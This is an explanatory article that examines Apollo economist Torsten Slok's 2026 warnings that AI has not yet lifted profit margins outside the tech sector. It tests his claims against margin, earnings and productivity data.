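# Torsten Slok's July 2026 Warning on AI Productivity and a Repricing of Markets

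## What Slok wrote and the background to it

On June 30, 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the American investment firm Apollo Global Management, published a note titled *AI: The ROI Runway Could Be Long Outside the Tech Sector*. He wrote that profit margins outside the technology sector showed no sign yet of rising, and that share prices based on a fast payoff from artificial intelligence (AI) would face a "painful repricing" if the payoff took years. The business magazine Fortune covered the note on July 6 in Rogelberg's *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype* (2026). Three days later, Slok published a sequel, *A Slower AI Payoff Would Be Everyone's Problem*, which extended the warning from AI companies to the whole economy.

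Slok holds a doctorate in economics and studied in Copenhagen and at Princeton. He worked at the International Monetary Fund, partly in the division that writes its World Economic Outlook, then at the OECD in Paris, and then for 15 years at Deutsche Bank. He joined Apollo in 2020. Apollo says the trade magazine Institutional Investor put his team at the top of its rankings for ten years. Apollo manages investments, lends to companies and sells retirement products. It describes itself as "a key financing partner" for innovative sectors, so it has business interests in the AI build-out. Slok's notes appear in *The Daily Spark*, a newsletter on the American economy, inflation and capital markets. A typical issue has a chart or two and a few paragraphs, which is enough to make one point but leaves little room to show the reasoning behind it.

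The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 of the largest companies listed in the United States. Seven of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) are known as the Magnificent Seven, and Slok calls the rest the S&P 493. Profit margin is profit as a share of revenue, so a company that takes in $100 and keeps $10 has a margin of 10%. Return on investment (ROI) compares what a firm gains from a project with what it spent on it, and the "ROI runway" is Slok's phrase for the time between a firm's spending on AI and a measurable return. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise without margins rising, because a firm that produces more per hour may pass the gain to its customers in lower prices or to its staff in higher pay.

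The hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, which build and rent out most AI data centers. Their capital spending (capex) is what they spend on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, and free cash flow is the cash from operations left after capex. Customers often pay for AI by the token, a small unit of text. A repricing is a fall in share prices caused by investors expecting lower or later profits.

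The S&P 493 includes Oracle and many other software and chip companies, but Slok's June note uses "the S&P 493" and "outside the tech sector" interchangeably. *Quantifying the productivity gains from AI adoption* (Slok, Shah and Galwankar, 2026) even counts Oracle among the hyperscalers.

### The argument of June 30

Slok's paragraphs run in a slightly different order, but his reasoning comes to this:

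1. The value of AI companies depends on other companies' profits. In Slok's words it "rests entirely on the promise" of higher margins, sooner or later, at the S&P 493 companies.
2. Those margins have not climbed. Slok plotted them against the margins of the Magnificent Seven, which have risen steeply since early 2023 while the rest stayed roughly flat.
3. Most of the economy adopts AI slowly. Software companies can build it into their products almost at once. Elsewhere, and above all in regulated industries with heavy equipment, firms first have to redesign their processes and settle who may use which data. Slok's list of slow sectors runs from health care, banking and energy to construction, education and the public sector.
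4. Falling token prices threaten the sellers' revenue. If the cost of a token approaches zero for most uses, Slok argued, there will not be enough revenue for all the hyperscalers, even if demand for computing power surges.
5. Share prices that assume a payoff in "five months" will therefore fall if it takes five years. Companies that see no quick return will also slow their spending on AI, and the sellers' revenue will suffer again.

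Slok's argument depends most on its opening premise, which he defends least. The premise treats the AI industry as a supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to the hyperscalers, the hyperscalers rent computing power to AI developers and other firms, and the money must ultimately come from insurers, retailers and manufacturers that find AI worth its price. The word "entirely" overstates this, because households also use AI and pay for it. Slok himself named them alongside businesses as a source of demand for computing power in *Torsten Slok's Mid-Year Outlook* (2026), an interview that Apollo released on the same day as the note. Even so, a build-out on this scale needs paying customers well beyond the technology industry, and his argument requires only that weaker premise.

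Slow adoption and cheap tokens are separate threats, though Slok did not distinguish between them. Slow adoption delays both the gains of AI's users and the revenue of its sellers. Cheap tokens could hurt the sellers even if every hospital and insurer reorganized itself by the end of the year, because the users would then keep most of the gain. Cheap tokens might also shorten the ROI runway, since a project that costs less pays for itself sooner, but Slok did not discuss this. Companies had begun to economize on tokens, for instance by sending simple requests to cheaper models, and Slok called this "an early warning" that the rollout of AI could go more slowly than expected. It could also be ordinary cost control by firms that have found the tool useful and now get a large bill for it.

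The note lacks evidence of what investors actually assume. Only one of its two charts, the one on margins, contains data, which come from Bloomberg and the data provider Macrobond. The other compares the earnings that investors expect with actual earnings under slow adoption. Both lines start at 10 in 2026 and diverge through 2029, but Slok (2026) captioned the values as "illustrative", so the chart does not measure the gap. The lines also stop two years short of the five-year delay in the text. "Five months" reads as a figure of speech too, because Slok had written in February that the technology's optimists talked of 12 to 18 months and that investors were starting to believe them. The July sequel supplied some of the missing evidence with analysts' forecasts of the hyperscalers' free cash flow.

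### The note and the headline

The claim that AI "hasn't delivered" comes from Fortune's headline, not Slok's note, and it is stronger than what he wrote.

Slok wrote that "so far there are no signs" of a rise in margins outside technology. He gave no productivity figure and discussed productivity only as a future gain, which slow reorganization "could delay" beyond what the market projects. His claims about share prices are all conditional. In his closing sentence, he wrote only that a mismatch in timing "could have significant implications" for many AI companies' valuations, and he gave no probability. Fortune called a repricing "very possible" in its headline.

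Rogelberg also wrote of expected earnings that "continue to outpace actual earnings", as though someone had observed the gap, which appears in the note only in the illustrative chart. This error is smaller, but it matters more to anyone trying to follow the argument. The article did quote Slok's closing sentence at length and report that Slok thinks the gains may still come, so anyone who read past the headline had most of what they needed to correct it. A shorter summary by a technology news site, The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains outside tech could take "well beyond" ...*, stayed closer to the note and kept both the conditional and the word "illustrative".

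The article also contains a good deal of evidence that Slok never cited. Rogelberg read the margin figures off his chart (about 15% to 25% for the Magnificent Seven, around 10% throughout for the S&P 493) and then went on to other material:

- an MIT study from 2025, in which only 5% of companies saw a meaningful return on pilot projects with generative AI;
- Ford's hiring of 350 veteran engineers to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that had not worked well;
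- IBM's plan to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States;
- a remark by Nvidia's Bryan Catanzaro that AI still cost far more than human labor;
- a Boston Consulting Group survey of about 12,000 frontline employees, half of whom did not use the time AI saved them for more strategic work;
- a case study of the digital services company Ricoh by Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School.

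The MIT figure comes from a separate study, not from Slok, though a headline that begins "Top economist says" could easily suggest otherwise. Objections to that study therefore don't affect his note. The added material also doesn't all support the same conclusion. The Ford and IBM stories are about staffing and give no return on investment. The Ricoh case supports Slok's point about slow adoption but counts against the headline. Ricoh's costs were three times higher than those of doing the work by hand, but it eventually tripled the division's productivity.

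### What Slok had argued before

A year earlier, Slok had expected the gains to come soon. His June 2025 note for Apollo, *Productivity Gains Are Coming*, cited a Census Bureau survey of 1.2 million firms, nine percent of which had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. Because that share was rising, he inferred that productivity was more likely to rise "over the coming quarters". This was weak evidence for a forecast, since the survey question measured only whether a firm used AI, not how much or to what effect.

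The economist Brad DeLong questioned this point in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* (the acronym stands for modern advanced machine-learning models), asking "But by how much?" He pointed to the history of electric power, in which engineers had the dynamo in the 1870s but factories took nearly half a century to reorganize around it. DeLong expected AI to add perhaps 1% to American output over a decade, and thought new uses that people would pay for would take a while to emerge, "at least as financial market horizons measure time". Slok took a similar position in June 2026.

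Slok moved in that direction unevenly. In January 2026 he still wrote, in Apollo's *Quantifying the Productivity Gains from AI*, that "we are in the early stages of a boom in labor productivity". The chart book behind that note was more guarded, and one slide was headed "Are productivity gains flattening?" Slok and colleagues listed six academic estimates of the yearly gain, from 0.07 to 0.6 of a percentage point, and called the literature inconclusive. They also showed AI use leveling off across firms of all sizes. Workers' time savings from generative AI rose from 1.4% of hours worked in November 2024 to 1.8% in May 2025, then slipped to 1.7% that August.

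By mid-February the tone had changed. *AI is everywhere except in the data* (Ma, 2026) reported that Slok had revived economist Robert Solow's 1987 quip that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Slok found that AI was likewise missing from the data on employment, productivity and inflation. He also saw no sign of it in the profit margins or earnings forecasts of the S&P 493, so he had made the central observation of his June note more than four months earlier. Some economists expect a J-curve, in which a new technology does little for measured output, or even lowers it, while firms invest and reorganize, and raises it later. Slok left open whether AI would follow this pattern.

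Later that month he went further. In Apollo's *Fed Pricing Reveals Market Expectations About the AI Adoption Pace* (2026), he wrote that the optimists were wrong about the effect on the economy as a whole, that adoption would take "much longer" than 12 to 18 months, and that the overall effect on productivity would be "much more muted" than they thought. The June note is more hopeful in one respect. In February Slok doubted both the size and the timing of the gain. In June he wrote of a productivity "hockey-stick", a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb, and asked only how long the flat stretch would last. He did not explain why he had dropped his doubt about the size. The difference matters for share prices because a late boom and a permanently small gain would justify very different valuations.

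Slok's worry about share prices goes back further than his doubts about timing. In July 2025, only weeks after he had predicted productivity gains within quarters, he warned that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 were more overvalued than their counterparts in the 1990s, as Fortune (2025) reported. His measure was the share price divided by the earnings analysts expect over the next 12 months. He was optimistic about the technology but uneasy about the price of its shares, and the two views are compatible. In February 2026 he raised his estimate of the tail risks to the American economy from 10% to 30%. Apollo's text of that note lists geopolitics, government debt and interest rates as possible triggers, along with the chance that AI "fails to meet expectations". The June 30 warning was new in giving slow adoption outside technology as the reason expensive shares might fall.

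Slok's statements about token prices in the weeks before the note are hard to reconcile. In the interview, recorded on June 8, he said that companies were reorganizing their use of tokens because tokens "have become more expensive". Four days later, he wrote in *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (Slok, 2026) that the price of a single token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while total spending on language models had roughly doubled since late 2025. By that account, cheaper tokens had brought sellers more money. By June 30 he was warning that tokens priced near zero could leave the hyperscalers short of revenue. The last two positions are compatible, because revenue rises only while use grows faster than the price falls, and that may not continue indefinitely. But Slok did not say what would cause growth in use to fall behind.

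The rise in spending is an instance of the Jevons paradox, which also underlies Slok's view of jobs. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper power. In an April 2026 note, Slok applied this idea to professional work and called it the "Jevons employment effect" (Apollo, 2026). He argued that if AI makes legal advice, accounting and consulting cheaper, people will buy more of them, and the number of firms and workers in those fields will grow. On June 1, he added the example of radiology in *AI Will Create More Jobs, Not Fewer* (Slok, 2026). After the cost of medical scans fell by 70%, doctors ordered many more of them, and radiologists' employment and pay both rose.

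Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, pointed out that the paradox applies only if high prices have been holding back a large demand, and nobody knows whether the world wants many more legal memos. The accounting industry as a whole grew as accounting software spread, but the software eliminated much of the work of bookkeepers. In the June interview, Slok conceded that some people, "though not many", might lose their jobs to AI, but argued that new businesses would more than make up for those losses.

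Slok's view of jobs did not change with the June 30 note, but it is in tension with the premise about margins. He expects AI to let small new firms take on work that used to require a large staff, and by Angelo's account he thinks such startups already compete with established companies on certain tasks. More competition tends to hold down the margins of the established companies that make up the S&P 493. AI could then greatly benefit the economy through cheaper services and new firms without producing the higher margins Slok is waiting for.

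Also on June 30, Slok spoke to central bankers at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, the remarks of fellow panelist Tobias Adrian (2026), an IMF official, carries that date. Slok told the audience that AI would affect financial stability whether it did better or worse than expected, according to Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026). His paper for the panel, *AI and Financial Stability* (Slok, 2026), gives a milder version of the note's warning. If AI falls short, he wrote, equities "could reprice" as investors revise their expectations of earnings growth, and AI companies' bonds may also come under pressure. But he thought any correction might be slower and more orderly than in earlier technology busts, because pension funds and insurers, which can wait decades for their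 money, finance much of the construction. The paper, unlike the note, also states which outcome he considered most likely, "a gradual and broadly positive transition".

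## Profit margins inside and outside the technology sector

Slok bases his case for a missing payoff on a June chart of profit margins. From early 2023 to early 2026, margins rose from about 15% to 25% at the Magnificent Seven and stayed near 10% at the S&P 493. He repeated the comparison in August, with a breakdown by sector, and again in October, by which time his wording had changed from "no signs" of a gain to "zero financial payoff". Within a week of the October note, the S&P 493 were on course for profits a third higher than a year earlier. The evidence suggests that his margin figures for the S&P 493 were partly out of date and that the profits came partly from something other than AI.

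### Two lines and a third

Slok's chart begins at a low point for the seven. In *从Mag7到Lag7！四年来首次，科技七巨头盈利增速不及标普493*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 樊 (2026) reported from FactSet data that the seven's earnings in the last quarter of 2022 were 30.6% lower than a year earlier, while those of the other 493 companies were 1.6% higher. Part of the rise from 15% was therefore a recovery from a bad year, and a chart that began in 2021 would probably have a gentler slope.

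Rogelberg also reported a third line. The Bloomberg 500 Index, which tracks much the same large American companies as the S&P 500, supposedly kept a steady margin of 12% over the three years. That can't be right if the other two lines are. The margin of a whole index is the average of its parts, weighted by revenue:

index margin = (seven's share of revenue × seven's margin) + (others' share × others' margin)

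If the seven have a margin of 15% and the other companies 10%, the combined margin is 12% only if the seven account for 40% of all revenue. If the seven's margin is 25%, their share has to be about 13%. A steady 12% would therefore mean that the seven's share of revenue fell by two-thirds in three years. In fact they began with a little over a tenth of the revenue and have grown faster than the rest. If their share went from 11% to 15%, the combined margin would have risen from about 10.6% to 12.3%. So 12% is a believable end point, but the line should have started lower. A rise that small is easy to mistake for a flat line on a chart that extends to 25%, and a similar rise in the S&P 493's margin would be just as easy to miss.

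The margin levels in Slok's chart are also uncertain. The data company FactSet put the margin of the whole S&P 500 at 14.8% in the first quarter of 2026. If the seven earned 25% on 15% of the revenue, the other companies must have earned about 13%, not 10%. Different definitions of profit probably explain most of the gap. FactSet generally uses the same earnings measure as analysts' forecasts, which often leaves out charges that a company considers one-off. Slok did not define the profit in his Bloomberg data. His chart is better evidence of the trend in margins than of how much the S&P 493 earn.

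### The August breakdown by sector

On August 9, Slok (2026) reviewed the index by sector in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* and described profit margins outside technology as "flat, cyclical or worse". Health care margins had halved since 2015. Margins were stuck near 6% for consumer staples, such as food and household goods, and near 8% for consumer discretionary companies, such as retailers and carmakers. Energy and materials had lost most of their gains from 2022 and 2023, and real estate was roughly flat. Where margins had improved, Slok attributed the gains to an ordinary cyclical recovery. He concluded that the AI boom was "only showing up in the sellers' margins, not the buyers'".

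The breakdown guards against the possibility that a few collapsing sectors had hidden a general improvement in the rest, but it is weaker as evidence about AI. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2025) confirms the squeeze in health care, giving the sector a margin of 7.3% in the third quarter of 2025, against a five-year average of 9.3%. But the decline started in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, so most of its causes are unrelated to AI. Slok also offered no test for telling a cyclical recovery from a gain due to AI, and if every improvement counts as cyclical, no margin could be evidence against his view.

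Sectors are also an imperfect substitute for the S&P 493. The standard classification puts Amazon and Tesla in consumer discretionary and Alphabet and Meta in communication services, so "outside tech" can include four of the seven companies that Slok wants to set apart.

Slok's remark about energy was already going out of date. Energy companies' profits in the second quarter of 2026 were 128.2% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth of any sector, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026). If margins had stayed the same, revenue would also have had to more than double. Slok's charts may average several quarters, which would delay when they show such a jump. The increase presumably had little to do with AI and came from the price of oil, in a year when war had cut Iran's exports to almost nothing.

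### Revenue per employee

Slok published another measure, revenue per employee, on June 8, three weeks before his note on the ROI runway. Apollo's *Still Waiting for AI to Trickle Down* (2026) showed it rising at the Magnificent Seven and falling at small listed companies. Duprey, in *Are the AI Boom's Benefits a Big Tech Monopoly?*, put it at about $270,000 for the Magnificent Seven, $195,000 for the S&P 493 and $122,000 for the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies. Since the start of 2023, it had risen by 20% at the Magnificent Seven and fallen by 14% at the small companies.

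Duprey did not state the period for the $270,000 in revenue per employee. Readers would naturally assume it is annual, but it is almost certainly quarterly. The seven companies together take in well over $2 trillion a year and have about 2.4 million employees, or close to $1 million per employee, and four times $270,000 is $1.08 million. The omission doesn't affect the ratios between the groups, but anyone comparing the figure with an annual salary would understate revenue per employee by a factor of four.

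Duprey treated revenue per employee as a measure of productivity, but it also rises when a company raises its prices, hands work to contractors or sells more of what other firms make for it. Nvidia designs chips and pays others to manufacture them, so its revenue is high relative to its staff. When its sales jump, the average for the seven companies rises even if nobody at the other six works differently. Duprey himself pointed to the job cuts at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet after they hired heavily from 2020 to 2022. Those cuts raised revenue per employee without any contribution from AI.

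In its note, Apollo attributed the small companies' results to higher interest rates, which hurt firms with weak credit. Higher rates explain these companies' profits better than their revenue per employee, because interest payments directly reduce profit. Expensive credit can lower revenue only indirectly, by holding back investment and sales.

In October Slok adjusted revenue per worker for inflation and found it still rising at the Magnificent Seven but flat at the S&P 493, as TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026) reported. The adjustment makes the comparison fairer, because inflation alone had raised every company's revenue since 2023. The adjusted measure also has a limitation, which matters most when AI makes a product cheaper.

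### The record profits of 2026

Margins for the S&P 500 as a whole rose quickly in the year up to Slok's October note. FactSet analyst John Butters put them at 13.1% for the third quarter of 2025. By the first quarter of 2026 they were 14.8%, a record in data going back to 2009, and First Trust's *Factoid* (2026) gave 16.9% for the second quarter.

Investment gains inflated the second-quarter margin. The July 31 issue of FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) reported that Alphabet had a net gain of $98.0 billion, mainly because shares it owned in other companies rose in value, and that Amazon booked $53.4 billion before tax, mostly on its stake in the AI developer Anthropic. Neither company had sold anything to earn that money. First Trust reported that the index's margin without these gains was 15.0%, still a record. Using data from the London Stock Exchange Group, Dhillon (2026) also arrived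 at nearly 15.0% in *S&P 500 Earnings Insight* and found that technology companies earned over a third of all profits.

FactSet (2026) reported that the third-quarter profit margin was the second highest in more than 15 years, which places it between the first quarter's 14.8% and the second quarter's 16.9%. In July, analysts had forecast a third-quarter margin of 14.9% (Butters, 2026).

The Magnificent Seven can't have produced this rise alone. Even without the paper gains, the index's margin rose 2.1 percentage points from 12.9% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. If the seven companies account for about 15% of the index's revenue, their own margin would have had to rise about 14 points that year to produce the whole increase, but Slok's chart shows it rising 10 points over three years.

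Earnings growth gives a rough estimate of how the S&P 493's profit margin changed. 樊 reported that, as of December 1, the 493 companies' third-quarter profits were up 34.7% from a year earlier. Profits at the Magnificent Seven were up 27.0%, the first time since late 2022 that they had grown more slowly than those of the 493. For the 493's margin to stay flat, revenue would also have had to grow by 34.7%, but Slok put growth in nominal GDP, the value of the economy's output before adjusting for inflation, at around 6%. If the 493's revenue grew by 10%, a margin of 10% a year earlier would have risen to about 12.2%. The 493's margin, which had been flat, had therefore very probably risen by the autumn of 2026.

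But little of the upturn looks like a return on using AI. The S&P 493 include the memory-chip maker Micron, which sells to the builders of data centers. In *Why strong headline earnings growth needs a closer look*, Nordqvist (2026) reported FactSet's finding that the whole index's third-quarter earnings growth, then 29%, fell to 20% without Micron and Nvidia. According to MarketWatch's *These surprising stocks could be some of the biggest drivers* (2026), analysts expected the five largest contributors to be Micron, Nvidia, Meta, the satellite company EchoStar and Boeing. Meta, EchoStar and Boeing ranked so high largely because they had taken heavy charges a year before, which made an ordinary quarter look excellent by comparison.

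Before the results came in, *A golden age of corporate profits* (Phillips, 2026) quoted Goldman Sachs's Ben Snider as expecting companies that supply AI infrastructure to provide more than half of the growth and ten stocks to provide over two-thirds. That leaves less than ten of the 29 percentage points for the other 490 or so companies. They were doing well, but growth of that size doesn't need AI to explain it.

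*Third-Quarter Earnings Are Going Well—Unless You're Big Tech* (Laidley, 2026) reported a decline of nearly $9 billion in the value of Alphabet's shareholdings and a $10 billion legal charge at Meta, which also distorted the results of the seven. Some of the apparent reversal between the two groups was therefore temporary, although analysts expected it to continue in the fourth quarter, with growth of 24.1% for the seven and 30.8% for the rest.

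On November 3 Slok wrote that S&P 500 earnings growth had "surged to nearly 40%", and that, going by the past relationship between earnings and nominal GDP, this would be consistent with nominal GDP growth of 10%. He did not state the period. Laidley cited a FactSet figure of 31.3% for the third quarter, and Phillips put second-quarter growth at 50%, so Slok's number may combine the two quarters. If so, it includes Alphabet's and Amazon's paper gains, which do not count toward GDP because they are not output.

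The national accounts exclude such gains. Phillips reported that, on that basis, after-tax corporate profits rose 18.2% in the year to the second quarter, and margins across American companies were among the highest on record. In *Record corporate profits*, Estrada (2026) put profits at 13.4% of GDP in late November, a level that might be hard to sustain.

Slok's November remark is compatible with his October note, because chip sales, higher oil prices and the absence of last year's charges can raise earnings even if no buyer of AI gains from it. One of his earlier notes is harder to reconcile with the June warning. Apollo's *No Impact of AI Expected for Corporate Earnings Outside Tech* compared analysts' forecasts for the two groups since April 2025. Forecasts for the Magnificent Seven had risen a great deal and those for the S&P 493 had barely moved, so Slok concluded that the consensus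 did not expect AI to improve profitability outside technology. Yet by June he held that the value of AI companies rested "entirely" on the promise that margins there would rise. Investors in AI companies may assume gains that the analysts who follow insurers and retailers have not put into their forecasts. If so, AI companies' share prices reflect the promised gains even though most analysts had expected margins at the S&P 493 to stay flat.

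### What a flat margin can hide

Duprey wrote that productivity gains "eventually need to show up in earnings". In a competitive market they don't have to.

A firm with revenue of 100 and costs of 90 has a profit margin of 10%. If AI lets it make the same goods for 5% less, including what it pays for the AI, its costs fall to 85.5. The effect on its margin depends on its rivals.

| Case | Revenue | Costs | Profit | Margin |
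|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before AI | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Only this firm cuts costs, and prices hold | 100 | 85.5 | 14.5 | 14.5% |
| All firms cut costs, and prices fall by 5% | 95 | 85.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| Rivals cut costs and prices fall, but this firm stands still | 95 | 90 | 5 | 5.3% |

If every firm saves the same amount and competes for customers, the price can fall to 95 and the profit margin can return to its original level. Productivity has still risen, because the firms produce as much as before with fewer resources, but the gain goes to customers. Profit in dollars falls slightly unless the lower price attracts more buyers.

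Revenue per employee would not show the gain either. Suppose the firm had 100 workers and now needs 95. Its revenue has also fallen by 5%, so revenue per worker is still 1. Correcting for general inflation does not help, because the price that fell was the firm's own. Revenue would have to be divided by that price to show that each worker now produces about 5% more. Slok's two measures are therefore not independent checks here, since neither shows a gain that firms pass on to their customers.

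The last row of the table bears on Slok's premise about the value of AI companies. A firm that refuses AI while its rivals adopt it earns 5 instead of 9.5, so it would gain by paying for AI even if the seller raised the price by any amount below 4.5. Yet the industry's margin never rises above 10%. AI companies can therefore have willing customers even if those customers' margins don't rise. They need each customer to be better off with AI than without it, whereas Slok tracks whether customers' margins rise.

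None of this establishes that customers have received such gains. Economy-wide margins are near a record, so companies as a group have evidently not been competing away everything they earn. The gains do not appear to have gone to higher pay either, because labor's share of national income, as Phillips noted, was at one of its lowest levels on record. According to Slok, inflation was still above the Federal Reserve's 2% target in November. Prices may have fallen, or risen less than they otherwise would have, in the few trades where AI does much of the work, but an average for 493 companies is too coarse to show it.

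A more general limitation is that the chart can't show what margins would have been without AI. An unchanged margin would prove that AI had no effect only if nothing else had changed, but over these three years companies also faced higher interest rates and, from 2025, new tariffs. Liberty Street Economics' *Effect of Tariffs on U.S. Small Businesses* (2026), a New York Fed study, found that most small firms in goods and retail reported financial difficulties because of the tariffs, and that about 80% of firms passed on at least part of the cost. These proportions may not apply to the S&P 493, since large companies have more bargaining power, but tariffs raised their costs too. AI could have raised margins by a percentage point while tariffs lowered them by the same amount.

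The error could also be in the opposite direction, because a strong economy and high oil prices may have supported margins while spending on AI reduced them.

AI is also a cost, and Slok wrote in August that the S&P 493 were "spending heavily" on it. If that spending was large enough to affect margins and they still held steady, then, other things being equal, savings from AI already roughly covered the cost. If the spending was too small to matter, steady margins are unsurprising.

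Any gain in margins from AI would probably be too small to distinguish from the S&P 493's ordinary fluctuations. Slok's January chart book put workers' time savings from generative AI at 1.7% of hours. If pay made up half of our example firm's costs of 90, and the firm cut payroll in proportion to the hours saved and kept all the savings as profit, its costs would fall by about 0.8 and its margin would rise from 10% to 10.8%. Real firms would gain less, because staff use some of the saved time for other things and the AI costs money.

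### How much of "zero financial payoff" survives

Apollo's October 24 note, *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, went further than the June one. Its summary states that AI has delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Its evidence was that profit margins and revenue per worker were rising at the Magnificent Seven but flat at the S&P 493.

Slok's explanation was that AI may be a great calculator, but in business "intelligence is mostly judgment" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case*). Judgment depends on context, and AI lacks an understanding of accountability, trust, culture and unwritten rules, which in Slok's view ultimately drive revenue and margins. Even cheap AI might therefore do little for mainstream companies.

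Slok's argument has shifted from how long returns on AI investment will take to how large the gains will be, a doubt he first raised in February. If AI lacks judgment, most of the gains may never come. Slok gave no data on what AI can or cannot do in a business to support this claim. The claim also applies more to revenue than to costs, because AI that only calculates well can still save a company a lot of money on tasks such as processing invoices, which don't require a feeling for unwritten rules.

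The contrast with the Magnificent Seven is weaker evidence than it seems, because their margins mostly reflect things other than gains from using AI. Nvidia's profits come from selling chips, and the cloud companies' AI revenue comes from renting out computing power. In April, during the chip makers' boom, Butters (2026) put the technology sector's margin at 29.1%, up from 25.4% a year earlier. Accounting also raises profits early in a building boom. When Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia, Nvidia records the revenue at once, while Microsoft spreads the cost over several years, so their combined profit rises before most of the expense is recorded.

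The seven also use AI themselves, and some of their savings may come from it, but that effect can't be separated from the effect of sales in their margins. Slok's August distinction between sellers and buyers was more accurate than his October distinction between technology companies and all others, because the latter puts Micron in the wrong group.

A narrower version of Slok's claim holds up well. Up to early 2026, companies that buy AI showed no visible gain in their combined profit margins, and the rise in profits since then has come largely from sellers of AI equipment, energy companies and easy comparisons with a bad quarter. This counts against the expectation that AI would lift profits across the economy within a year or two. But average margins can't support the much stronger claim of "zero", since they would look the same if the gains were small, if other costs had absorbed them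 or if customers had received them. A better test would compare heavy and light users of AI within the same industry. A price cut affects both alike, so a gain that is invisible in the industry's average would still appear as a gap between them, like the one between the adopter's 10% and the holdout's 5.3% in the example above.

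## Whether AI shows up in productivity statistics

Gains that firms pass on to customers as lower prices don't show up in profit margins, but they should still appear in official productivity statistics, because statisticians adjust output for price changes. American productivity has grown faster since 2023 than it did before the pandemic, but it is uncertain how much of that is due to AI. Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity at the national level, while an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis implies that AI accounted for roughly a quarter of the growth in 2023 and 2024.

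### Measuring output per hour

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026) defines labor productivity as an index of real output divided by an index of hours worked. Real output is adjusted for price changes, and hours worked include those of business owners and unpaid family workers. Productivity growth is therefore roughly real output growth minus growth in hours.

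The headline figure covers the nonfarm business sector, which is most of the private economy. Its quarterly growth is usually reported as an annualized rate, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. An annualized 3.6% is about 0.9% in the quarter, so small quarterly changes look large. Comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier gives a steadier measure.

Economists split the growth into three parts, as Slok and colleagues did in their January chart book:

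labor productivity growth = contribution of capital + contribution of labor composition + total factor productivity growth

Output per hour depends on how much equipment and software each hour of work has behind it, the skills and experience of the workforce, and total factor productivity, which is whatever remains, including better ways of working. A country can therefore raise its output per hour just by buying more machines. A test of Slok's argument should look at whether the buyers of AI produce more with what they have, and output per hour can't separate that from the effect of extra capital.

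### Why a change in trend takes years to establish

If growth in a typical year is one percentage point above or below its trend, the average over *n* years has a standard error of 1/√*n* points. Economists who want a change in trend to be at least twice the standard error before they believe it need about (2 ÷ change)² years of data. A rise of 1.5 points would take about two years to establish, a rise of 0.6 points about 11 years, and a rise of 0.07 points more than 800. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that economists know the old trend exactly and that nobody revises the data. The statistics can therefore rule out a huge, immediate AI boom fairly quickly, but they are nearly useless for detecting a small gain.

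The revisions are large. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for the six quarters from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 but left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. The St. Louis Fed had used a figure of 2.3% for productivity growth in 2024, whereas a March 2026 summary from the exchange operator CME Group gave 3.0%. The difference of 0.7 percentage points, which probably comes from revisions, is bigger than the largest yearly AI effect in Slok's chart book.

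Even an accurate figure doesn't show whether faster growth will last. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said it is "extraordinarily difficult" to identify such shifts as they happen, according to Reuters' *Fed's Williams* (2026). He said expectations adjust gradually, so the economy tends at first to behave as if a permanent increase in productivity growth were temporary.

### The figures for 2026

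In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Productivity grew at an annualized rate of 3.6% in the quarter, with output up 3.7% and hours up 0.1%, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

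About a month later, on December 8, the Bureau revised the annualized rate up to 4.9% and the yearly gain up to 2.4% because the economy had grown faster than first thought, Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reported. The second quarter's annualized rate was 2.1%, and the rate for the last quarter of 2025 was 1.8%, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). Together with the yearly gain, these rates imply about 1% for the first quarter of 2026, so a single quarter from those twelve months could suggest either a slump or a boom.

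The longer averages are more informative. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the last quarter of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the business cycle from 2007 to 2019. That acceleration began three years before ChatGPT was released. Batten reports in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* that productivity grew by 2.7% a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. The timing of this growth fits AI better, but AI can hardly explain much of the growth in 2023, because Census data showed fewer than 20% of establishments using it for any business function even in early 2026.

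The Kansas City Fed found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the recent productivity gains, even as AI spread more widely. Manufacturing productivity rose at an annualized rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter by the first estimate, and it fell among makers of nondurable goods, such as food and chemicals.

Weak hiring accounts for part of the rise in output per hour. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) that slow growth in the labor force was holding down total hours while output kept rising. This is more a description of the arithmetic than an explanation, because something must still let the same number of hours produce more. AI may also have contributed to the hiring slowdown. Goldman saw signs that some companies hesitated to hire because they anticipated gains from AI, although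 the overall correlation between AI adoption and labor market outcomes was small and statistically insignificant.

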